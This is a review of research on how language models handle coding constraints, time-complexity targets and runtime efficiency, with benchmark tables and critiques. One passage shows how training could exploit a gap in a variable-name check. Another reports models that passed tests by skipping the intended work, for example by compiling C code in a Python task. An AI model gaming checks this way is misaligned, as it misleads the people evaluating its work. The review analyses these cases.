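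The same model with the same rules avoided most of the agent's original violations once it received precise feedback, so inability can't explain those violations. But the experiment doesn't show whether the agent had overlooked the rules or overridden them, because an error message both reminds the agent of a rule and requires it to act. Repeating the rule before the agent finished, without reporting a violation, would help distinguish the two explanations. The violations that remained after feedback all concerned the source code itself, the category that includes naming and style.

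### Training on constrained tasks

Training can change how a model responds to constraints without a checker or feedback at the time of use. The first difficulty is finding enough examples whose constraints can be satisfied and automatically verified. Yang and colleagues created their collection of examples, IFEvalCode-Instruct, in two ways.

In forward generation, they chose the kinds of constraint first and had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B write a task containing them. In backward generation, the model first wrote a task and a solution, then listed constraints that the solution already met, which became part of the task. They kept only solutions that passed tests of both the output and the constraints. They then trained the same model on the remaining examples and called the trained version ControlledCoder.

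| Training data | Correct | Met the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.9% | 20.7% |
| Forward tasks | 34.5% | 26.4% |
| Forward and backward tasks | 38.2% | 30.4% |
| The same, after a second round of generation | 40.3% | 34.2% |
| After a third round | 40.5% | 33.2% |

Correctness and compliance rose together, although the gain in compliance is probably overstated, since the final model's published scores for IFEvalCode's eight programming languages average 28.6%, not 34.2%. The backward tasks were added to the forward ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method or the extra data helped. Backward generation has the advantage that every task comes with a solution, but its constraints describe code that the model wrote freely, so they will tend to match the model's defaults and may teach it little about overriding them.

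**Searching for constraints that a model fails.** *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution*, by researchers at Yale and ByteDance, addresses this weakness. It starts with 27 constraint templates, each with a check based on the syntax tree. One bans intermediate variables, a kind of constraint that the four 2025 benchmarks left out. The system adds constraints to a problem one at a time until the model in training fails. After each addition, a language model must adapt the existing solution to pass all the checks and output tests, which proves that the constraints are compatible.

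The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 4,241 such problems. If c is 1 for correct code and 0 otherwise, and f is the share of constraints met, the reward is:

$$r = c + f + 2cf$$

The reward is highest, at 4, for correct code that meets every constraint. Correct code that meets half of them gets 2.5. Code gets 1 if it is correct but meets none of the constraints, or if it meets them all but doesn't work.

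Full-compliance rates rose on the Python parts of two existing benchmarks:

| Model | IFEvalCode, before and after | CodeIF, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.0% → 61.4% | 7.2% → 30.1% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 46.7% → 61.0% | 15.2% → 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 41.9% → 65.7% | 13.5% → 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.6% → 71.0% | 25.0% → 41.5% |

A judge model scored these answers. Yang and colleagues' check functions passed only 33.3% of the original 32B model's Python answers on IFEvalCode, so the improvements are more informative than the absolute rates. Removing parts of the search procedure changed the two smallest models' full-compliance rates by less than five points, and sometimes raised them. Most of the improvement probably came from training on verified constraints, regardless of how the system selected them.

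Many of the newly compliant answers didn't work. The share of IFEvalCode answers that were both correct and fully compliant rose 10.5 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 15.2% to 25.7%, much less than its 33-point gain in full compliance. For Seed-Coder-8B, the share rose only from 29.0% to 31.4%. Training may have taught the models to satisfy constraints on problems they still couldn't solve.

Making the reward stricter didn't solve this. In one variant, the model earned credit for constraints only if its code was correct, and it learned worst of the three variants tested. Such a rule gives little information about constraints to a model that often writes incorrect code. When Biagiola and colleagues instead trained the small Gemma-2-2B only to satisfy their type checker, the share of tasks it solved with ordinary decoding fell by 3.7 points. The same training raised Qwen2.5-32B's score under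 constrained decoding by 5.3 points, reversing about half of the drop the checker had caused.

It's also unclear how far the training carries over to new kinds of constraint. Several of the 27 templates closely resemble those in CodeIF, such as defining a global variable with a given name or avoiding `for` loops. The researchers checked that the training problems didn't repeat the wording of the test problems, but they didn't check whether the models improved on constraints unlike those they were trained on. None of the original templates concerns efficiency. Rewarding efficiency would require measuring something other than the syntax tree, such as running time.

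Reinforcement learning can also exploit gaps in the checks. The published check for a forbidden variable name looks only at ordinary assignments, so it would miss the name in a loop:

```python
# Constraint: no variable named total
total = 0              # the check finds this
for total in prices:   # the check misses this
    print(total)
```

On its own, the loop would pass and earn the full reward for that constraint.

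## Tests of whether models can judge and hit a complexity target

A model that breaks an efficiency constraint may have misjudged how fast its code is, may be unable to write anything faster, or may never have considered speed. Researchers therefore test three abilities: identifying the time complexity of finished code, writing code that meets a stated complexity target, and choosing a fast enough algorithm when the prompt doesn't mention complexity. A model can do well on one test and badly on another.

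### Costs that the code doesn't show

The complexity of a program can depend on a single word. This function checks whether a list contains the same value twice:

```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    seen = []                 # or: set()
    for item in items:
        if item in seen:
            return True
        seen.append(item)     # with a set: seen.add(item)
    return False
```

With a list, `item in seen` compares the item with the stored values one by one, so 100,000 different items take about 5 billion comparisons. With a set, the function needs only 100,000 lookups. Both versions have one loop and look nearly the same, but the list version takes O(n²) time and the set version takes O(n).

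Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, collected more cases where the visible code is misleading:

| Code inside a loop over n items | Growth it suggests | Usual growth in Python | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `queue.pop(0)` | O(n) | O(n²) | Removing the first item shifts all the others |
| `s += c` | O(n²) | O(n) | Python can extend the string without copying it |
| `t = s`, then `s += c` | O(n²) | O(n²) | The second name for the string forces a copy |
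| `product *= i` | O(n) | More than O(n) | Multiplication slows down as the number gets longer |

Even the set version's loop can become quadratic if someone who knows how Python hashes integers chooses values that collide in the set. Its worst case is therefore O(n) or O(n²), depending on whether the analysis allows for hostile input.

### Measuring complexity by timing

It would take experts far too long to label a large collection of programs by hand, so Chambon and colleagues built a framework that estimates complexity by running them. It works on Python solutions to programming-contest problems:

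1. A language model writes a short parser for each problem, which splits the input text into separate values, such as a number and a list.
2. The framework enlarges these values, separately and together, up to about 3,000 times their original size.
3. It runs the program ten times on each input and records the time and memory used.
4. It fits a curve for each complexity class to the measurements and picks the class with the smallest error, with a penalty for complicated classes.
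5. It combines the results for the different values, which lets it distinguish O(n + m) from O(n × m).

*From Effectiveness to Efficiency* (2024) used a simpler version of the same method with seven types of curve. For most classes, the fitted curve has the form

$$T(n) \approx a\,h(n) + b$$

where h(n) is n, n log n, n² or another growth function, and the fit chooses a and b. The speed of the computer mostly affects a and b, so this method depends less on hardware than a comparison of raw running times.

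Neighbouring complexity classes are hard to tell apart. When the input grows from 1,000 to 2,000 items, running time grows about 2 times for O(n) and 2.2 times for O(n log n). A little noise can hide that difference, so the framework needs a wide range of input sizes. When Chambon and colleagues limited growth to 32 times the original input, the framework reproduced only 44.4% of its own labels. It reproduced 96.6% when they used the full range but ran each input once instead of ten times.

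Human reviewers agreed with the framework on 84% of time labels and 82% of memory labels, in samples of 125 programs each. Errors in the labels matter little for comparing models. When the researchers deliberately corrupted about 15% of the labels for the time-prediction test, at most two of 45 pairs of models changed order. But the errors lower the absolute scores, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong.

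### Naming the complexity of existing code

The time test has 640 human solutions to 311 problems, and the memory test has 636 solutions to 308 problems. Chambon and colleagues kept only problems with solutions in at least two complexity classes. They instructed models to assume that inputs can grow without limit, because in early trials some models had reasoned that a contest's input size limit made every program constant-time.

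The benchmark reports three scores. Suppose a problem has one solution in O(n) and another in O(n²), and a model identifies only the first correctly:

- Pass@1 averages over the classes, so the model gets 50%.
- Best@1 counts only the fastest class, so the model gets 100%.
- All@1 requires every class to be right, so the model gets 0%.

These are the results for predicting time complexity:

| Model | Pass@1 | Best@1 | All@1 |
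|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering O(n) | 39.5% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 64.2% | 75.4% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 63.1% | 74.5% | 41.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.8% | 69.2% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 69.7% | 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.7% | 66.3% | 23.0% |

The best All@1 was 41.4%. Best@1 is almost useless for this task, because always answering O(n) scores 68.5%, which is higher than Llama 4 Scout's score. All@1 is more informative, because the same answer can't be right for two classes, but it understates models' ability because some labels are wrong. Problems in this test have about two classes each, so if label errors were independent, a perfect analyst would reach an All@1 of only about 71% (0.84²).

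Even with that allowance, the models often misjudged code they could read in full. This is a reason to check efficiency constraints by timing the code rather than by using a judge model.

Memory was harder to predict. The best All@1 was 15.1%, from Qwen3 32B, and reasoning models had no clear advantage. Llama 4 Scout tended to underestimate memory use, with 59.7% of its errors exactly one step below the label. The prompt asked for the extra memory used, not counting the input, and Chambon and colleagues think reasoning models misunderstood this definition.

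*Analyzing Prominent LLMs* (2025) examined the complexity that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and DeepSeek reported for LeetCode problems. The mix of complexity classes differed between models, but this doesn't show which model chose better algorithms. A model that reports more low-complexity solutions may write faster code, or it may just tend to give simple answers.

### Writing code to a target

In the second test, the model must write a program that solves the problem and falls into the requested class. The first row below is a baseline in which Llama 3.1 70B never saw the target:

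| Model | Correct code, no target | Pass@1 | Best@1 | All@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, target not shown | 30.3% | 12.1% | 19.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, target shown | 29.6% | 14.2% | 20.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 20.6% | 30.2% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 70.1% | 29.2% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 80.0% | 33.5% | 51.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.0% | 29.1% | 43.5% | 6.5% |

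The highest All@1 was 6.5%, and for memory targets it was 5.6%. All@1 understates how often models meet requests for fast code, because it also requires a working solution in each slower class, which users rarely want. Best@1 is closer to ordinary use, and the best model scored 51.8% on it.

In the two Llama 3.1 rows, showing the model the complexity target raised Best@1 by only 1.3 percentage points. Much of the score for the fastest class therefore reflects what a model would have written without the target.

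**Inability or default.** If models lacked the skill to write efficient code, they should do worst on the fastest class. In fact, every model did worse on the slower ones. The published results also make it possible to calculate how much of each model's working code hit the target:

| Model | Working code, fastest target | Share of it on target | Working code, slower target | Share of it on target |
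|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 80% | 65% | 80% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 70% | 67% | 70% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70% | 62% | 70% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 58% | 42% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38% | 47% | 36% | 34% |

Models wrote working code about equally often for both kinds of target, but hit the slower targets much less often. Slower targets go against what the models do by default. When models missed these targets, 61% to 94% of their attempts were faster than requested, depending on the model, and at most 12% were slower. The framework labels some crashing programs O(1), which inflates the share counted as faster. That can't explain the pattern for Nemotron-Ultra, because most of its failed attempts at slower targets were working programs.

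The default doesn't explain every failure, since about a third of the working code from the three strongest models also missed the fastest class. Labeling errors could explain some of these cases, but probably not all. In the others, the model wrote a slower program than the best human solution even though the prompt stated the target.

Qwen3 32B's score for meeting every target rose from 6.5% with one attempt to 26.1% with ten. The model could therefore write many of the required solutions but rarely did so on the first attempt.

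One published failure suggests that models may also miss a complexity target because they treat it as an upper limit. The task was to choose which of n segments on a number line to remove so that the rest overlap as much as possible, using an O(n log n) algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B instead produced a correct O(n) solution, which stored the largest left end and smallest right end before and after each position. Its reasoning text rules out O(n²) and describes the method's O(n) time as acceptable.

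The benchmark counted this as a failure, although the model had judged the complexity correctly and treated the target as an upper limit, which is what big-O means in mathematics. Someone who asked for O(n log n) code would normally be happy with O(n).

Chambon and colleagues also tested a less ambiguous prompt that used big-Theta, the notation for growth at exactly the stated rate. With this prompt, All@1 rose from 8.3% to 11.7% for Qwen QwQ 32B, another reasoning model, but fell from 2.1% to 1.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Ambiguity may therefore explain some failures by reasoning models, but most remained with the clearer prompt.

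The researchers note that a model could turn an O(n) solution into an O(n log n) one by adding an unnecessary sort, and they take its failure to do so as a sign of poor understanding. However, the framework ignores terms that add very little to the measured time, and Python's built-in sort is fast, so the extra sort might not always change the complexity label. Deliberately wasting time also conflicts with nearly everything a model learns about good code.

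A model's ability to name a complexity class is only weakly related to its ability to write code in that class. For each of ten models, the researchers compared success at the two tasks on the same problems. The correlations for time and memory ranged from 0.04 to 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model's correct explanation of why O(n²) is too slow is therefore little evidence that its next program will avoid O(n²).

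### Choosing an algorithm when the problem changes

Contest problems usually imply a complexity target without stating it. If a list can have 300,000 items and the time limit is one second, an O(n²) method needs around 10¹¹ steps and is far too slow, while an O(n log n) method finishes well within the limit. A model can work out the target from these limits, or it can recognise the problem and reuse a known solution.

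Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *ALGOBENCH*, tried to separate these possibilities by changing familiar problems so that the old solution fails. One original problem asks for sums over parts of a fixed list. A program can solve it by storing running totals:

```python
totals = [0]
for x in items:
    totals.append(totals[-1] + x)
# sum of items[left:right]
answer = totals[right] - totals[left]
```

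The changed problem also includes updates that add a number to every item in a range, and its queries return the largest value in a range instead of the sum, so running totals no longer work. The reference solution uses a lazy segment tree, which stores results for nested blocks of the list and postpones updates until they are needed. Each operation takes O(log n) time.

Other changes raise the input limit or add a rule that defeats a greedy method, which takes the option that looks best at each step. Song and colleagues generated 1,212 candidates from 300 problems and kept 598. For each one, they required the old solution to fail and checked a new solution against a slow but reliable method on small inputs.

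A program gets credit for time complexity only if it passes the tests and three further checks. The first estimates complexity from the syntax tree, the second looks for signs of the expected algorithm, and the third measures how running time grows. Together, the three checks matched the reference labels on 91.8% of 280 programs, compared with 74.5% for timing alone.

The newest models tested were GPT-5.4, from early 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. Each was tested on 52 problems. Newer models have since replaced both, so the results don't show what current models can do.

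| Result | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems solved, one attempt | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Changed problems solved, one attempt | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| Changed problems solved, five attempts | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Correct and within the time target | 54.1% | 60.9% |
| Wrong answers that reused the old algorithm | 19.2% | 12.8% |

Both models did much worse on the changed problems. That doesn't prove they had memorised the originals, because many changes also make a problem harder. For example, a lazy segment tree is harder to write than running totals, even for a programmer who has seen neither problem.

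The last row is more direct evidence of reuse. Most wrong answers from these two models did not copy the old algorithm. Reuse was more common in GPT-4o, an older model. The researchers classified 400 of its failed answers and found that 42.3% used the old solution, 21.8% used a relevant but slow method, and only 9.0% had ordinary bugs.

Song and colleagues also tried showing the original problem to the model. They conclude that this can increase reuse of the old algorithm, based on the share of wrong answers that used it. For GPT-5.4, that share rose from 19.2% to 27.5%, but the model also gave fewer wrong answers, as its success rate rose from 55.8% to 70.7%. As a share of all its answers, reuse barely changed, from about 8.5% to 8.1%. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Flash shows an increase from about 2% to 11%.

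The evidence in the paper that models write correct code that is too slow is weaker than it first appears. The paper compares the share of answers that are both correct and fast enough with success over five attempts, but extra attempts alone can create a gap. When the comparison uses success on single attempts, GPT-5.4's gap is only 1.7 points. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of answers that are both correct and fast enough is higher than the share that are correct, which is impossible if both figures count the same answers.

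The five older models have fully verified results on only 11 problems, so each problem is worth 9.1 points. GPT-4o's success rate and time score differ by that amount in one set of results. On one of the 11 problems, all the sampled programs passed the tests but used an invalid greedy method. That problem alone could account for the gap, which would then reflect wrong programs rather than slow ones. The average drop for the older models is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as both 31.6 and 16.0 points.

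A larger test raised the input limit in steps from 2,000 to 200,000. Performance fell most between 10,000 and 50,000, where many O(n²) programs start to exceed the time limit. At each level, the share of answers that met the complexity target was 4 to 7 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Some correct programs missed the target, but far more answers failed the tests.

Asking the models to reason before writing code raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 55.8% to 69.9% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 56.5% to 74.1%. Both models could therefore find suitable algorithms for some of the problems they had failed without reasoning.

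### Why models misjudge complexity

**Models usually judge complexity from the code's text, without running it.** A programmer can also time the program on larger inputs. *CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on records of running programs. Each record lists the line that Python executed and the values of the local variables afterwards. The team collected records from more than 120 million functions.

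In an experiment with smaller, 8-billion-parameter models, adding these records raised accuracy at predicting a program's output from 44.6% to 73.9%. The experiment didn't measure complexity. *CWM* also reports complexity tests of the finished model, but that model's training also included reinforcement learning and other new data, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the records.

Such records may also be of limited help because they show which lines ran but not how long each one took. In the duplicate example, `item in seen` appears as one step whether Python compares 99,999 values or does a single lookup. A model could learn from the records to count passes through a loop, but not to detect this difference in running time.

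**Library calls hide computation.** The list and set versions show how this could mislead a model, but there is little evidence that it often does. In one published answer, DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B correctly noted that searching a list takes O(n) time. Chambon and colleagues don't report separate scores for programs with hidden computation, so their results can't show how many errors it causes.

The researchers tested a prompt that told models to work through ten steps, including stating the cost of each Python operation. Llama 3.3 70B's All@1 for predicting time complexity rose from 33.7% to 36.1%, but Qwen QwQ 32B's fell from 40.3% to 31.8%. They attribute the drop to overthinking. A more specific explanation is that the prompt also told models to assume hostile inputs that cause collisions in sets. The framework's inputs would never cause such collisions, so a model that followed the instruction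 could predict a different complexity from the label for an ordinary use of a set.

**Training rewards correct output.** Chambon and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do poorly on complexity because no reward in their training checked it. A comparison of two related models partly supports this. DeepSeek made its R1 Llama 70B by training Llama 3.3 70B on answers written by the reasoning model R1:

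| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Writes correct code | 43.4% | 70.1% |
| Predicts time complexity, All@1 | 33.7% | 41.4% |
| Predicts memory complexity, All@1 | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Writes code in the fastest class, Best@1 | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| Writes code in every class, All@1 | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Correctness improved far more than complexity prediction. Most of the gain in Best@1 came from more code working, since the share of working code that fell in the fastest class rose only from 58% to 67%.

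However, output tests can still reward speed. A contest program fails if it exceeds the time limit, so a reward based on contest tests can favour fast algorithms, but it would never reward a program for being slower when the prompt asks for that. This may explain the models' strong tendency towards fast solutions, though the explanation is inferred from the pattern of scores. Using the timing framework as a reward during reinforcement learning would test it directly.

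**Labelled examples are scarce.** Earlier collections ranged from 932 to about 10,000 programs and sorted them into only five time-complexity classes. This shortage may not be the main problem, though, because training on more labels helped little. Chambon and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on 20,000 solutions to 2,000 problems, and its All@1 for predicting time complexity rose only from 33.8% to 36.5%. Training it to write code that meets a time-complexity target lowered its All@1 on that task from 3.1% to 1.2%, and its code was also correct less often in general.

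Scarcity could still matter, because this training used human solutions rather than worked explanations of their complexity. A model could learn that a program is O(n²) without learning how to count its steps. The models had probably also seen many of the slower solutions, since the test problems come from a public collection that includes them, but this evidently didn't make the models likely to write them on request.

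## Measured running time of the code that models write

A complexity label doesn't show how long a program takes on a given input, and two programs with the same label can differ greatly in speed. Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSEffi-Bench*, give an example from pandas. Both lines below compute a running maximum within each group of a table, with the same output:

```python
df.groupby("k").cummax()                       # one call into the library
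df.groupby("k").apply(lambda g: g.cummax())    # one Python call per group
```

The second line takes roughly ten times as long because Python has to call a function for every group, a difference that only a timing test would show.

Timing shows how fast a program runs only on the inputs that the tester chose. A program that takes n² steps beats one that takes 100n steps whenever n is below 100, so tests with small inputs can favour the algorithm that is slower on large ones. Such tests can also hide real differences in speed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, cites a rerun of 1,538 tasks from four efficiency benchmarks. Only 6.11% of the solutions that the benchmarks supplied as fast were significantly faster than the standard ones on the supplied tests.

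Timings also vary from run to run. One team that Kadam cites found that running time varied by 12%, while the number of instructions the processor executed varied by only 0.03%. Instruction counts are therefore easier to reproduce, but they leave out the time a processor spends waiting for data from memory.

### Speed of accepted solutions

EffiBench-X, a 2025 benchmark, compared code written by models with code written by human experts in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go. The models' code was consistently less efficient, and the gap was larger in Java, C++ and Go than in the other three languages.

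Kadam reran the benchmark in 2026, scoring execution time relative to the expert solution and giving no credit to programs that failed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48% and Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 62%. Opus 5.5 solves far more contest problems than Gemma, so its lower score is probably due to slower code rather than more failures.

Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026), in *PerfArena*, compared 13 models in seven languages and finished measuring on 4 November 2026. Each model had one attempt at 99 LeetCode problems, chosen because their accepted solutions vary widely in speed. It also had one attempt at each of 10 heavier programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a collection for comparing the speed of programming languages. The published prompt doesn't mention speed, so the results show the models' defaults rather than their response to an efficiency constraint.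 The comparison works as follows:

1. A judge tests each program, and only accepted programs go on to the timing stage.
2. One computer with a dual-core laptop processor runs every accepted program and repeats each time measurement seven times.
3. Whenever two models have solved the same problem in the same language, the faster program wins a "duel". Differences within the measurement noise count as a tie.
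4. A statistical model gives each language model a strength s that best fits the results of all the duels:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

The researchers had planned to use LeetCode's own timings, but these were too noisy. When they submitted the same program five times, the slowest reading was typically 1.26 times the fastest, and in the worst case 8.5 times.

The table shows seven of the models. The win rate is a model's average chance of beating another model on speed.

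| Model | LeetCode, solved | LeetCode, win rate | Heavier programs, solved | Heavier programs, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.7% | 62% | 100.0% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 58% | 97.1% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 98.0% | 53% | 97.1% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.8% | 51% | 92.9% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88.5% | 47% | 34.3% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.1% | 39% | 78.6% | 29% |
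| Grok 4.6 | 98.4% | 39% | 90.0% | 45% |

Across both sets, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other model beat significantly in running time, energy or peak memory. On LeetCode problems that Astra and the model compared with it both solved, the other model's programs took on average 1.14 to 1.61 times as long as Astra's, with Grok 4.6 the slowest. On the heavier programs, the range was 1.20 to 3.61. A ratio of 1.6 is far smaller than the gap between O(n) and O(n²) on large inputs, so much of the LeetCode difference probably comes from constant factors.

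Astra leads mainly in speed. Energy use followed running time closely because the processor drew nearly constant power. Peak memory didn't differ significantly between any two models on LeetCode.

Timing only accepted programs can make a model that fails the hard problems look faster than it is. GPT-5.4-mini's accepted LeetCode programs took on average 1.90 times as long as the fastest solution any model found, and Astra's took 1.73 times as long. By those averages, GPT-5.4-mini's code is about 10% slower than Astra's, but on the problems both models solved, it was 23% slower. GPT-5.4-mini solved only 73% of the hard problems, and the ones it missed evidently allow a wider gap between slow and fast solutions.

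Duels avoid this error because they compare models on the same problems, but they can't include programs that failed. Programs that exceed the judge's time limit count as failures, so the slowest code is never compared. When two models have solved few of the same problems, it is also hard to distinguish a weak result from a strong one. On the heavier programs, GPT-5.4-mini solved only 24 of 70 cases and won 31% of its duels, yet it was statistically tied for the lead in speed.

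Some programs were fast because they avoided the intended work. Opus 5.5 answered one Python task with a program that compiled and ran C code, which made it 64 times faster than the next-fastest solution. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.5 wrote four programs that should have built trees in memory but computed the result from a formula. All five passed the output tests, but Rua and colleagues removed them from the speed rankings.

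The comparison includes no human solutions, so it doesn't show how close Astra's code comes to the best possible. The problems and many of their fastest solutions are also public, so the models may have reproduced code from their training data. Their code could be slower on new problems.

### Data science and large optimisation problems

Gong and colleagues did include human solutions. They built 1,000 data-science tasks from questions about slow code on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and tested 16 models. For each task, they collected the correct programs and scored each one by its running time t, compared with the fastest and slowest in the collection:

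$$\text{score} = \frac{\log t_{\max} - \log t}{\log t_{\max} - \log t_{\min}}$$

The human solutions averaged 86.6%, and the best model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, averaged 73.6%. In the median task, the slowest program took 14.5 times as long as the fastest. With that spread, the human score corresponds to a running time about 1.4 times the fastest, and Kimi's to about 2.0 times.

Kimi's average covers only the 40.2% of tasks it solved. GPT-5.4 solved 66.9% and scored 71.7% on those. If unsolved tasks count as zero, GPT-5.4 leads with 48.0% and Kimi falls to 29.6%.

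The comparison also favored the human solutions. Two experienced programmers started from an accepted answer on Stack Overflow, each wrote a solution, and then chose the faster one or combined the two. They discarded tasks where their solution had no clear advantage over a simple approach. The humans' lead therefore shows that faster code was possible, but not that a typical programmer would write it.

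In one analysis, 79.1% of the efficiency problems involved more than algorithmic complexity. A common example is a Python loop over values that a library could process all at once. Such loops accounted for 29.6% of the problems in code from open models specialised for code, compared with 7.3% in code from leading closed models. Classifying code only by its algorithmic complexity would miss many of these differences.

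The choice of algorithm matters more in large optimisation problems, such as planning delivery routes. *FrontierOR* (2026) contains 180 tasks based on research papers, and each task has five large test cases. The model reads a description in words and writes a program, which gets one processor core and one hour per case. To succeed, the program must find a valid solution within 1% of the one found by Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, and take no longer than Gurobi did. The program is allowed to call Gurobi.

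The best of the 12 models, Claude Fable 5 from June 2026, succeeded in 39% of cases. The results show where it failed:

| Condition met by Claude Fable 5 | All 180 tasks | 50 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid solution | 69% | 65% |
| Also within 1% of Gurobi's | 60% | 53% |
| Also at least as fast as Gurobi | 39% | 51% |

On the full set, slowness alone accounts for 21 percentage points of the failures, and invalid solutions account for 31. On the hardest tasks, slowness accounts for only two points. Gurobi usually ran for close to the full hour on those tasks, so almost any program that found a good solution in time was fast enough. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that Fable 5 wrote faster code for them.

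In a further experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol revised the best first attempts on the hard tasks, using feedback on validity, solution quality and speed. With up to 20 candidate programs per task, the best revision method raised success on unseen test cases from 51% to 78%. The share of valid, good solutions rose almost as much, from 54% to 80%, so most of the gain came from finding better solutions rather than finding them faster.

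### How often slow code causes failure

Two studies appear to disagree about how often models fail because their code is too slow. *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) created variants of contest problems and found that the main causes of failure were complexity errors and choosing the wrong kind of algorithm. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026) found one time-limit failure among 314 rejected solutions, while 263 gave wrong output and 50 crashed or didn't compile.

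| | Zheng and colleagues | Jha and Jha |
|---|---|---|
| Models | About 20, from 2024 and 2025 | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Problems | New variants of existing problems | 315 existing Codeforces problems |
| Tests per problem | 50, including 20 designed to expose slow code or errors in unusual cases | At most 3 public examples |
| Time limit | 3 times the fastest reference solution | 5 seconds per test |
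| Cause of failure | Chosen by a language model | Recorded when the program runs |

The tests probably explain most of the disagreement. One of the *UniCode* variants asks for the k numbers in a list whose product is largest. The original problem had about 13 numbers, but the variant allows 200. Some models still tried every combination:

```python
best = max(math.prod(c) for c in combinations(numbers, k))
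```

There are at most 1,716 combinations of a given size with 13 numbers, but about 10⁵⁹ with 200 numbers and k = 100, so the program would never finish. A method that builds on the results for shorter lists needs only about 200 × k steps. The public examples on Codeforces are usually tiny, so a program that tries every combination would pass them immediately.

Jha and Jha counted such a program as correct if its output was right on the examples, so any missing time-limit failures are probably among the 316 accepted solutions, not the 314 rejected ones. They acknowledge that their light tests partly explain the result. Running the accepted programs on Codeforces' full tests would show how many are too slow.

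The choice of models explains less of the difference. Sonnet 4.6 is newer than the models in *UniCode* and may write faster code, but GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, had no time-limit failures either.

The studies also label failures differently. In *UniCode*, a language model received the failed program, a working solution and the failed tests, and could assign several causes to one program, so a program that was both wrong and slow could count as a complexity error. Jha and Jha recorded one verdict per program. Their rule ranked a time-out above a wrong answer, so wrong answers wouldn't have hidden time-outs that occurred. But a slow program that gave wrong output on a tiny example still counted only as wrong.

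Other results from Zheng and colleagues don't depend on these labels. OpenAI's o4-mini did 37% worse on variants that required a more efficient algorithm for larger inputs. The 20 tests designed to break programs lowered Claude Sonnet 4's overall score by 13.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the 20 random tests. Some of those failures will have been wrong answers rather than slow code. But performance in ALGOBENCH also fell as inputs grew, so the fact that programs almost never exceeded the time limit on Codeforces examples is poor evidence that models choose efficient algorithms.

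### Asking for speed and training for it

A general request for efficient code doesn't seem to help. Kadam gave Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models an instruction about code quality that mentioned efficiency. The main measure was EvalPerf, a benchmark that runs programs on demanding inputs and compares their instruction counts with those of reference solutions. With one answer per task, the instruction lowered all four models' scores by 0.2 to 5.7 points, though the smallest drops were within the margin of error. With four answers per task, it produced no significant improvement and lowered Gemma 4 31B's score by 9.2 points.

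In the earlier studies in the review, no single efficiency prompt worked across models, and prompts to save energy had no consistent effect when tested on six models and three kinds of hardware. These prompts were mostly general requests, but stating an exact complexity target also made little difference to Llama 3.1 70B in BigO(Bench).

Specific advice about existing code looks more promising. Gong and colleagues used their classification of efficiency problems to guide revisions and improved efficiency by up to 14.7%. In another experiment that Kadam describes, giving CodeLlama 70B a report of the time and memory used by each line reduced the running time of its programs by 9.6%. Giving it only the totals, from which it couldn't tell which part of the program to change, increased the running time by 51.9%.

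Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, including 22 meant to improve efficiency. All 22 produced programs that ran faster than a single ordinary answer on EffiBench, the predecessor of EffiBench-X, but only nine improved the EvalPerf score.

Kadam gives little weight to the timing gains because running times are noisy. But noise is unlikely to produce gains in all 22, especially since only 2 of the 44 techniques with other aims produced faster programs. The two benchmarks use different tasks, and a program can run faster without executing fewer instructions, for example by using memory better. EvalPerf also groups reference solutions by performance, so a small improvement may not change a program's score. The techniques may therefore give real but limited gains that don't carry over to every kind of task.

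The evidence on training is weaker. Kadam trained the two Gemma models in three ways, but the training favoured code that passed tests and had few linter warnings, and didn't reward speed. When the trained and original models each generated four answers and kept the best-ranked one, their EvalPerf scores didn't differ significantly. These results are little evidence of what directly rewarding speed could achieve.

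Such a reward is hard to design. If running time varies by 12% between identical runs, training can reward a program that ran faster only by chance. Counting instructions instead would reduce this problem, but the review also finds that training for efficiency can reduce correctness.

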